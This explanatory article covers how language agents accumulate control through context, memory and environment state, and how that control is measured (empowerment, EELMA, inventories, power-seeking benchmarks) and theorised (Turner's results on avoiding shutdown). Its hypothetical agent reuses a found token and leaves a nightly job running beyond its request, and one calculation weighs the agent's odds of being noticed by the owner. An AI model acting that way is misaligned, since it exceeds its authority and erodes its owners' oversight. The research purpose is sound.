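# How Context Length, Persistent Memory and Episode Horizon Affect the Control Language Agents Accumulate

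## What do context, memory and episode length mean for a language agent?

A language agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can read observations, choose actions and use tools such as a command line or a web browser. People use these agents to repair software, answer customers and keep routine jobs going. While working, an agent can gain control of things it did not control at the start, for example by finding a password, writing a file that other programs read, starting a process or obtaining a permission. Some of that control ends when the agent stops, and some lasts for months. How much lasts depends on where the agent's work leaves traces and how long the agent runs, while how much people notice depends on how long they keep watching.

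### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a model to take actions. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

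The model keeps nothing between queries, so Codex resends the whole history each time. An event from five minutes ago can influence the next action only if the prompt contains text about it or the agent encounters its effects. Those effects do last, and Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, while its closing message mostly marks the end of the turn.

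Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the full system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent. Separating these parts is useful here because they vary independently. For example, someone can give broad credentials to a weak model or no authority to a strong one.

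### Three places where the past survives

The **context** is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. The context length is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic lists context windows of 1 million tokens for its recent models in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can still run out of room. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces older context with a summary so that the run can continue.

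Compaction loses different information in different products. Claude Code writes a structured summary, then rereads up to five of the files the agent has used, preferring the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Rules for one part of a project, which entered the context when the agent opened a file there, are summarized along with everything else. So an agent can lose the exact wording of a restriction halfway through a run while all the processes it has started keep running.

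**Persistent memory** is information stored outside an agent's context and available to it in later episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or a time limit. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, and Anthropic describes two mechanisms for carrying information between sessions: instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. Both load into the context at the start of every conversation. This kind of memory can influence an action only after it is loaded into the context.

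**Environment state** is everything else that the agent's actions can change, such as files, accounts, permissions and running processes. It can keep having effects even if the model never reads about it again. For example, a program that the agent started yesterday keeps running whether or not it is mentioned in the model's context today.

Memory and environment overlap more than these definitions suggest. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as ordinary files that developers can export and manage. Claude Code's instruction file for a project can sit inside the project folder, so a developer who restores an old copy of the folder also resets part of the agent's memory, perhaps without meaning to. The model's weights are a fourth carrier. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats them as a form of memory alongside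 the context and external stores. But only training changes the weights, and the agent loop described above involves no training.

Zhu and Cai divide persistence more finely, into six kinds. Interaction persistence, which keeps a conversation going over several turns, belongs to the context. Three kinds fall mostly under persistent memory: task persistence (work that can pause and resume), episodic memory (stored observations and reflections) and skill persistence (procedures the agent can execute again). Environmental persistence means the world stays changed, or keeps changing, outside the agent's view. Authority persistence means credentials or permission to act outlast the interaction in which the agent first had them.

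In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classify the same concepts by what is needed to govern them. Their "object state" includes remembered events, facts, preferences, skills, unfinished tasks, state shared between agents or users, and trigger conditions, which are stored rules for acting unprompted. Each such object has a "governance envelope", which covers who permitted its use, for which user and task, with which credentials, where it came from, and how to delete or reverse it. "External commitments" are effects the agent has already had on the world, such as a payment or a sent message, and often can't be literally undone. Of the 435 works they coded, 72 dealt with authority and only 27 offered any mechanism for rolling back. They call the collection a scoped map rather than a census, so the proportions are rough, but researchers have clearly paid more attention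 to how agents store state than to how that state can be rolled back.

A reset restores the context, the memory or the environment state to a fixed starting point, so the term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which.

- Compaction shortens the context and touches nothing else.
- Clearing the context, or opening a new session, removes the conversation. The notes load again and the files stay as they were.
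- Deleting the memory removes the notes, although an agent in the middle of a run still has in its context whatever it loaded earlier.
- Restoring a virtual machine from a saved image removes the files and processes that the agent added to that machine. It does not recall an email or delete a row in another company's database.

Partial resets can also cause problems. Ding and colleagues describe what happens when a harness returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint without reversing its effects on the outside world. The agent generates slightly different requests the second time, so outside services treat them as new and an irreversible action happens twice.

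### Four lengths of time

Context length is the amount of text that fits into a single query. Run length is the number of steps or hours an agent acts in one episode. The planning horizon is how far in the future consequences can lie and still influence the agent's present choice. The evaluation horizon is the period over which an evaluation observes the agent and counts the consequences of its actions. People often use "long-horizon" to refer to several of these at once.

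An agent can work on a task that is too long to fit in its context. Chen and colleagues note that a harness can make room by summarising or discarding intermediate results, at some risk to correctness. Anthropic's engineers, as quoted by VentureBeat, say that agents on long projects normally work in discrete sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. As part of their solution, they use an initial agent to set up the environment in which a coding agent then works.

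Conversely, an agent can have long-term memory without ever running for long, like an assistant that stores a user's preferences but otherwise handles brief, unrelated requests. Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state accumulated before the current prompt or task. An agent that wakes once a day and reads its stored state therefore qualifies, while one that runs without pause but wipes everything between requests does not. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a long-horizon task, which ends when its one objective is settled, and a long-lived setting, in which users, files, rules and decisions persist across many tasks.

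Planning horizon is the hardest of the four to observe, and it is easy to mistake for run length. An agent can spend ten hours fixing one error message after another without considering anything beyond the next step, while another can run for thirty seconds and schedule a job because of what will happen next month. Chen and colleagues varied how agents planned while keeping the kind of task constant. On data tasks that required tool calls, agents that committed to a full plan and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used a half to a third of the tokens. Even a written plan is imperfect evidence of planning horizon, since a model can list twenty steps without the twentieth affecting its choice of the first.

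The evaluation horizon is how long the observer watches. A test that ends at 5 p.m. misses what a program does at 3 a.m. the next day, no matter how long the agent ran or how far ahead it planned.

The "time horizon" in discussions of AI progress is different from all four of these. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, which Zhu and Cai explain as the time people need for tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. It describes how difficult the tasks are. Zhu and Cai stress that it does not measure how long an agent can safely go unattended.

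### Accumulated control

An agent's accumulated control is whatever ability to affect future states it has gained through its earlier actions and still holds. If an administrator gives an agent a database account at the outset, the agent has access but has not accumulated that control. If the agent obtained a password last week and the owner has since changed it, the agent no longer has the control the password gave it, even if the old password is still in its notes. Researchers quantify control with measures such as empowerment, which expresses how much an agent's actions can determine future states.

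Capability is distinct from accumulated control. A model may be able to write a scheduled job without ever having had a machine to run it on. Accumulated control can also be legitimate, as when a user asks for a nightly backup and wants it to keep running. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control beyond what the task requires or the owner has authorised. An agent can end up with surplus control without any power-seeking, because nobody asked it to clean up, and an agent that does seek power may fail to gain any.

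Much of the confusion in practice comes from treating the memory of something as authority to act on it. Ding and colleagues include authority among the properties to check for every stored item, and let a record influence an action only under a current, unrevoked authority. Software seldom enforces this. Anthropic states that Claude treats its instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and that anyone who needs to be certain an action is blocked should use a hook, which is code that runs before the tool call. So a note that forbids or permits the use of a password neither blocks its use nor authorises it. Zhu and Cai consider durable permissions a different kind of risk from durable memory for much the same reason. A permission keeps working after policies change and assumptions expire, so they want explicit conditions for renewing and revoking it.

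### The nightly report

Suppose a company's nightly sales report fails to arrive one Monday, and a user asks an agent to fix it. In this first episode, the agent reads the log and sees that the script cannot log in to the sales database. It searches the machine and finds a configuration file containing an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it log in. It points the script to the token, and the report runs. Before finishing, the agent writes a note in its persistent memory with the file's location. The agent could have read the file from the start, but it had to search to learn where the file was. The note keeps that location available for later episodes.

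Two weeks later the report fails again because the network dropped during the night. The second episode starts with a fresh context, but the note loads and the agent goes straight to the token. This time it also schedules a job that logs in at three every morning and reruns the report if it is missing. The choice of scheduler affects whether the job can run after the session ends. Claude Code has in-session tasks, which need an open session, and cloud tasks, which need neither a session nor the user's machine and run without permission prompts. It also restores unexpired in-session tasks when a user resumes the session. In this example, the agent uses the machine's own scheduler, so the job is a standing process, meaning that it continues after the episode that started it.

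In the third episode, a month later, a user asks the agent to rename a column in the report. What the agent can use depends on what somebody restored beforehand. In the table, "Environment" means the machine, restored to an image from before the first episode. That image already contains the token's file.

| Restored before the third episode | Location of the token | The token | The nightly job |
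|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | In the note | Works | Runs |
| Context and memory | Lost until the agent searches again | Works | Runs, with no note of it |
| Context and environment | In the note | Works | Gone |
| Context, memory and environment | Lost until the agent searches again | Works | Gone |

With the memory erased, the job still logs in to the database every night, but the agent cannot adjust or stop the job unless it happens to find it. Whether the job counts as part of the agent's control depends partly on why someone is asking. An owner worried about damage should count it, while someone predicting the agent's next move might reasonably leave it out.

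Restoring the machine removes both the job and the repairs, so the report breaks again. Any note about the job is now false. The note about the token is still correct, so the agent can get back to the database in one step instead of searching as it did in the first episode. If the agent had copied the token itself into its notes, deleting the configuration file would not have cut off its access either.

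The token works in every row because no reset affects the database that accepts it. Only revoking the token there would end the access, and the note would then be harmless. Until that happens, the agent can log in even during an episode whose task, renaming a column, gives it no reason to. Whether the job is authorized depends on what the user asked for in the second episode. Dou and colleagues observe that a single request can contain both a one-off piece of work and a lasting change to how later work is done. "Fix last night's report" covers the repair, but a program that logs in every night from then on would need a request closer to "make sure the report always arrives".

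## How is an agent's control measured, and how far ahead does the measure look?

By the end of the nightly-report example, the agent had a token for a database and a job that ran every night. Counting these as two units of control would not be very informative, since a token for an empty test database would also count as one unit. Researchers who want a single number usually ask how many different futures the agent can bring about, which depends on how many steps ahead they look.

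### Empowerment

The best-known measure of an agent's control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, and they wanted one measure for all three. Counting the available actions wouldn't work, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. So they treated a sequence of n actions as a message that the agent sends and its own sensors receive n steps later. If someone could infer a lot about the actions from the final sensor reading alone, the choice of actions had a large effect on that reading.

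Information theory expresses "a lot" as mutual information. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each sequence, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any way of picking could give, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum ranges over all probability distributions on action sequences. The result is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it later senses. The formula does not include a goal or reward.

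Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the field also titled *Empowerment*, derive a simpler version for worlds without randomness. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the end state minus the uncertainty left once an observer knows the actions. Without randomness, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty, so mutual information equals the uncertainty about the end state. This is largest when the agent makes every reachable end state equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states the agent can choose among. They illustrate this with a 100-square maze where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but these lead to only 11 to 46 different squares, depending on the starting point, so empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

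### Sixty-four records

Suppose an agent uses a customer database that always shows one record on screen. Four records are available without logging in, and one of them is shown at the start. Another 60 require a login that takes four steps. Opening a record takes one step, and logging in doesn't change which record is shown. If we count only which record is open at the end, the agent's empowerment is as follows.

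| Horizon | Agent starts logged out | Agent starts logged in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 steps | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| 5 steps or more | 6 bits | 6 bits |

A logged-out agent with four steps can log in, but then has no step left to open anything new. It can still end on only four different records, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With a fifth step, it can end on any of the 64 records, which is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible end states, so the rise from 2 to 6 bits means 16 times as many.

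A short horizon is better for detecting control the agent has accumulated, and a long one for detecting control it could still acquire. The right-hand column shows how much the agent's measured empowerment rises when it logs in. The rise is 4 bits with a horizon of one to four steps but zero with a horizon of five, because the five-step measure taken before login already counts the records the agent could reach by logging in.

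Salge and colleagues describe how the horizon in their maze can be too short or too long. Something just beyond the horizon could change the agent's options completely without affecting its score. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 squares from any square, so every square scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a junction. Long horizons also take much more computation, because five possible actions at each step give about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps.

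What we count also affects the result. If the sensor in the database example also registered whether the agent was logged in, the four-step figure for a logged-out agent would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In the original definition, control counts only as far as the agent perceives it. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you have no empowerment over it. The same would apply to an agent whose nightly job emails a report that the agent never reads.

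The maximum also doesn't depend on what the agent knows. One of the sequences an agent could type contains the correct password, so an agent that has never seen the password gets the same 6 bits as one that has. Salge and colleagues describe a variant that averages over all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. If any of a thousand passwords might be the right one, no fixed sequence works in more than a few of those situations, and empowerment drops. Information that narrows down the situation, such as a note in persistent memory, can raise it again. Letting the agent react to what it reads along the way can also help, though most of the work Salge and colleagues review fixes the action sequence in advance.

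### Effective empowerment and the discount factor

An agent may fall far short of the best it could do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore proposed effective empowerment, which they calculate under the policy actually in use. They wanted to train assistants that increase a human's influence over the future. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea to language agents.

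Their definition starts with an agent in state s that takes action a. Draw a random delay, let the agent carry on as it normally would, and note the state s* when the delay is over. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a and s* given s, averaged over the states the agent visits:

I(a ; s* | s) = average of log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

The numerator is the probability of the later state given the starting state and the action. The denominator is the probability of the later state given only the starting state, averaged over the actions the agent tends to take there. If the ratio is 1, the action did not change the probability of the later state.

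In the database example, with a delay of one step, a logged-out agent that opens each of its four records equally often scores 2 bits, the maximum. An agent that always opens the same record scores zero, although it has the same access. The score for a state can't exceed the uncertainty about which action the agent will take there, so an agent that always logs in when it reaches the login page would score zero for that decision, whatever access the login gives it. Song and colleagues get variation by running their agents on many different goals. A monitor watching a reliable agent do one routine job would see much less variation.

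The definition also relates a later state to a single action rather than to a whole sequence of actions. If the agent opens record 12 and then thirty others, its choice of record 12 may not affect what is on the screen at the end. A login that stays valid still matters thirty steps later, so actions with lasting effects count for more at long delays.

The length of the delays depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues draw each delay from a geometric distribution, which is equivalent to starting at zero and repeatedly either adding one step, with probability γ, or stopping. The probability that the delay is at least k steps is γᵏ, which is also the total weight the measure gives to consequences at least k steps away.

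| Consequences at least this far away | Weight if γ = 0.9 | Weight if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 59% | 95% |
| 10 steps | 35% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | about 60% |
| 200 steps | under 0.0001% | 13% |

The average delay is 9 steps for 0.9 and 99 steps for 0.99. Song and colleagues used 0.9 to calculate the theoretical maximum for one of their test games. At that setting, an agent would get almost no credit for finding a credential that first becomes useful 50 steps later.

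The evaluator chooses the discount factor, so its value provides no evidence about how far ahead the agent plans. Even a value close to 1 can't extend the measurement past the last recorded step.

Myers and colleagues proved that, as γ approaches 1, an agent with high effective empowerment must also earn a high average reward across possible goals. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, that every state is reachable, and that the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their expected reward. The first assumption fits office work poorly, because almost every possible state of a customer database is one that nobody wants. Song and colleagues therefore treat the link between empowerment and capability as a hypothesis to test.

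### Estimating it from text

In a small game, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action leads to each later state. Text makes this much harder, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but would count as two. Song and colleagues built an algorithm called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to get around this. It works in four steps:

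1. **Sampling.** From recorded runs, EELMA draws triples consisting of an observation, the action the agent took there, and an observation from a random number of steps later in the same run.
2. **Embedding.** A pretrained language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small trainable network compresses it to 32 numbers. Different descriptions of the same state should get similar embeddings.
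3. **Scoring.** EELMA learns two scores. One is for how well the later observation fits the current observation alone, and the other for how well it fits the current observation together with the action. The training is contrastive, meaning that each score has to pick out the true later observation from a batch of alternatives taken from other runs.
4. **Subtracting.** With ideal training, the two scores approach log [P(o* | o) / P(o*)] and log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o*)], where o is the current observation and o* the later one. Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it removes P(o*), which is just how common the later observation is overall. This leaves log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o)], the text version of the ratio in the definition. EELMA averages it over all the triples.

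For example, suppose an administrator's page appears 80% of the time after the agent types a particular password, but 20% of the time across everything it does from the login page. The log ratio is log₂ (0.8/0.2) = 2 bits when the page appears and log₂ (0.2/0.8) = −2 bits when it doesn't. Typing that password therefore scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

In practice each score also contains an error term, and with finite batches the two errors may not cancel, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Small differences between two estimates therefore don't mean much.

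### How well the estimates hold up

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games where they could calculate a reference value by counting. In Gridworld, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid among boxes that fenced it in, left a route open, or could slide out of the way. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. EELMA's estimates put the states in a similar order to the direct counts, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. The estimates matched the direct values less closely in size, averaging 0.149 bits against 0.134 in Gridworld and 0.223 against 0.295 in the Tower of Hanoi.

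A small language model then reworded the game descriptions in many ways. Direct counting became inaccurate, with typical errors of 0.30 bits in Gridworld and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13. The Tower of Hanoi result is hard to reconcile with one in the paper's appendix, where EELMA's average estimate on reworded text falls to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the direct value. That estimate would wrongly suggest that the agent had almost no influence on the game.

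Asking a language model to judge empowerment directly did not work well either. Given the definition and statistics about the transitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced scores 10 to 25 times too high. But the prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 10 rather than a number of bits, so the size of that gap isn't very meaningful.

No reference value exists for realistic websites, so Song and colleagues checked whether empowerment correlates with success there. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of a shopping site, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-like forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. Empowerment's correlation with discounted reward, which gives less credit to successes that took more steps, was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites, but the relationship was flat on the shopping site. Pooled across all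 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

That is fairly weak support, particularly with only four models to compare on each site, but the alternatives tested did worse. Simple statistics, such as the number of different pages the agent visited, reached 0.16 at most. Empowerment has an advantage over page counts in principle, because an agent that clicks at random visits many pages without its choices steering it anywhere in particular.

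The detailed results also suggest that the measure favors faster agents. GPT-4o had higher estimated empowerment than o3 on all four sites, even though o3 completed a larger share of the tasks on three of them. o3 generally needed more steps, which lowers discounted reward. This may be reasonable when evaluating efficiency, but it is awkward when evaluating control, because an agent that takes twenty steps to get administrator rights ends up with the same rights as one that takes ten.

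### Influence, intent and other people

EELMA uses only observations and actions, so two agents whose runs look the same get the same score, even if a user asked one of them to log in and told the other not to. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. They suggest using the estimates to find influential actions, such as a successful login, that deserve a closer look. Deciding whether an action was authorised takes other evidence, such as the user's request and the agent's permissions. Activity unrelated to the task can also produce high scores.

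The number of bits also doesn't reflect what is at stake. An agent that can choose among 1,024 desktop backgrounds has 10 bits of empowerment, while one whose only choice is whether to delete a company's customer records has 1 bit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a related general result about empowerment and attainment, a measure that takes a list of possible goals and asks how likely a person would be to reach each one if they tried. Someone who can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. But someone with high empowerment may not be able to attain many goals, because all their influence could be over things that no goal on the list depends on. The paper's simulations of random environments also included a measure that falls between the two,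 which is how much a run reveals about the goal the person was pursuing. The three measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

An attainment measure needs a list of goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid. This drawback may be acceptable to a company worried about its own systems, since it can probably name the outcomes that matter most, such as reading the payroll or deleting the backups. Turner and colleagues also bring in value. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they understand power as an agent's ability to achieve valuable states in the future.

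Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. Suppose the agent in the nightly-report example persuades an administrator that the database token should never expire. In theory, the definition would cover the administrator's new belief, because a complete description of the world would include it. But EELMA works from the text the agent observes, so the persuasion can affect the estimate only once it has a visible result, like a reply or a new permission. If the administrator agrees silently and acts a month later, the estimator has nothing to use.

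### Taking an inventory

A more direct approach is to list what the agent holds. Before an episode, an evaluator records which credentials work, which files the agent can write to, which processes are running and which jobs the scheduler contains. Afterwards, the evaluator makes the same list and compares the two to exclude access the agent had at the outset.

Several recent benchmarks measure part of an agent's control. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business system with a reference state in 507 test cases, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts every change an agent makes that isn't on an explicit list of authorised changes, even when the agent completes its task. Both include a standard for what the agent was supposed to do, which empowerment lacks.

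*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures power-seeking more directly. Its agents administer a Linux machine through ten consecutive tasks in a single session. The researchers define the minimum permissions and resources each task requires, and anything the agent acquires beyond that counts against it. For example, when the task is to configure remote login, a warning sign would be an agent that also adds its own key to the root account. The scores come from language models that read the command log and the agent's stated reasoning. These judges tended to flag too much, so the researchers had to correct the scores using human annotations. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model.

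*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) proposes having a language model examine the state an agent leaves behind. The paper points out that safety checks on agents mostly rely on the record of what the agent did and said, which can include the agent's own excuses. Automated checks of the final state also have a weakness, because someone has to write them in advance. For example, a check that watches one folder for a copied file passes an agent that copies the file somewhere else.

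Inventories and empowerment estimates therefore fail in different cases. The table shows how each measure treats things an agent might have gained, assuming the inventory covers the agent's machine, notes and accounts, and the estimate is based on text observations, as EELMA's is.

| What the agent has gained | Inventory | Empowerment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A working token it has never used | Included | No effect |
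| A nightly job whose results it never reads | Included | No effect |
| A password the owner has since changed | Included, unless someone tests it | Little or none, as typing it achieves nothing |
| A colleague's promise of access next month | Missing, unless it is in the notes | None until the agent observes some result |

Maximum empowerment includes the unused token if the horizon is long enough for the agent to use it, whereas effective empowerment depends on what the agent tends to do. The inventory is more useful to an owner deciding what to revoke, because an agent that hasn't used a token may still use it later.

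But an inventory has no natural unit. Ten writable files may matter less than one credential, and a credential's importance depends on what it opens, which may be on a system the evaluator can't inspect. The evaluator can roughly weight an item by calculating empowerment with and without it. In the 64-record example, a valid login session is one line in the inventory. Revoking it reduces the agent's one-step empowerment from 6 bits to 2, so the session accounts for 4 bits. It also helps to record who authorised each item and for which task, as in the governance envelope that Ding and colleagues describe.

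## Why would a longer horizon make control worth acquiring?

An agent usually has to put in effort to gain control before it benefits from it. In the nightly-report example, the agent had to search the machine before it could use the token. Suppose that getting into a database takes an agent 20 units of effort over five steps, and that access then saves it 1 unit on every later step. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how many steps are left and how much weight the agent gives to the distant ones.

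If every step counts equally, the access is useful for N − 5 steps of an N-step episode, so the net gain is N − 25. The agent loses 5 units in a 20-step episode, breaks even at 25 steps and gains 75 units in a 100-step episode.

Now let the task go on forever, but let the agent discount the future, so that a benefit k steps away has a weight of γᵏ. (This γ describes the agent's own planning. The γ in effective empowerment is the evaluator's choice.) The benefits start after five steps, so together they are worth

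γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

The discounted benefit of access is about 5.9 units when γ is 0.9 and about 95 when γ is 0.99. The agent gives up 20 units at the start to get access, so it ends up worse off in the first case and much better off in the second, although the task never ends in either. Access becomes worth acquiring when γ rises above about 0.96.

So run length and planning horizon separately limit the value of control. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never recovers its 20 units, however long it runs. An agent with 0.99 recovers them only if the episode lasts at least 29 steps. But if a token takes only one step and 1 unit to acquire, the agent comes out ahead from the third step, so even a short-sighted agent in a short episode has a reason to take it. A longer horizon therefore makes the most difference to control that takes many steps or units to acquire.

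### Turner's theorem

The calculation assumes we know what the access is worth to the agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what we can predict when we don't know the agent's goal. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with finite lists of states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that maximize discounted reward.

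They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and it is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. The measure reflects how good the best available future would be for a typical goal, whereas empowerment reflects how many futures the agent can choose among.

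For example, suppose an agent is at a fork. One branch shuts it down permanently, and the other leads into a corridor with three rooms, where the agent has to pick one room and stay there. Every state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1. Whatever the discount factor, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

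With these rewards, the probability that the corridor is the better branch is 1/2 + γ/4, so the agent's choice depends on γ.

| Discount factor | Chance that the corridor is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| Close to 1 | 75% |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the corridor and shutdown are equally likely to have the higher one. With γ close to 1, the brief stop in the corridor hardly matters, and the agent chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four places where the agent could end up. In this example, a longer horizon makes the corridor's power count for more in the decision without increasing that power.

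The main theorem of Turner and colleagues covers the longest horizon, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unending run. A lasting outcome is anything the agent could keep doing forever, such as staying in one room or cycling between two. If swapping the labels on some states would turn one set of lasting outcomes into part of a larger set, then, under some further conditions on overlap, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set.

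"Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Being shut down is a single lasting outcome, and a working agent can usually reach many others, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

The theorem depends on a fully observable world, an exactly optimal policy, and enough symmetry for one set of outcomes to contain a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues also proved a result that holds at every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that they describe as hard to satisfy. Their most widely applicable result is therefore about agents with an unlimited horizon. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains power when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends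 on the environment.

Optimal agents don't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Agents that are not optimal

No trained language model is an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

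The paper's introductory example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings, in which the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry, or eats an apple. The agent's settings give each ending a number, and the agent picks the ending with the highest one. If the ghost has the highest number, swapping it with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive. So for every arrangement of the numbers that leads to death, two lead to survival. In general, if every arrangement that produces outcome A can be shuffled in n distinct ways to produce B, then at least n times as many arrangements favor B. The argument also works for an agent that picks endings at random and for a simple learner that tries different actions and keeps the best. It fails for an agent that does the same thing whatever its settings are.

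The paper's longer example, the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows how the horizon affects this. Suppose the agent has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If changing the settings changes only the agent's first move, most settings lead to one of the other four moves, and the agent dies. If changing the settings changes where the agent ends up much later, most settings lead down the ladder, because nearly everything else in the game requires being alive. Most settings therefore lead to survival only when they concern later consequences.

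The effect of a longer horizon also depends on the agent's ability. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, could not get out of the game's first room, so rewards placed in other rooms could not influence what it learned. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since being able to train agents for many different tasks is part of what makes a method useful. They present this as speculation and say their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

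### Would it be worth the trouble?

Both papers count possible goals, which may not be representative of the goals that people train into models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli add that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues that reward.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's goals are random and power would help it reach them, the agent won't necessarily pursue power. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many of the things he wants to do, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be mistaken to stop and acquire resources on the way. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes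 the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it is much harder to establish that agents will pursue power, partly because an agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them.

The opening calculation left out the chance of failure, which can make a long horizon a reason for caution as well as a reason to acquire control. Suppose the agent earns 2 units a step from its ordinary work, and that if it tries to get into the database, the owner may notice and stop the agent after the fifth step. If the risk of this is 10%, the expected gain from each later step is 0.7 units instead of 1, and the break-even point moves from 25 steps to about 34. If the risk is above one in three, the attempt has an expected loss at every episode length, and the loss grows with length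 because the agent has more future work to lose.

Gallow finds that random goals make a rational agent somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. The last tendency resembles what Turner and colleagues found. But he finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources, and he considers the biases he does find weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

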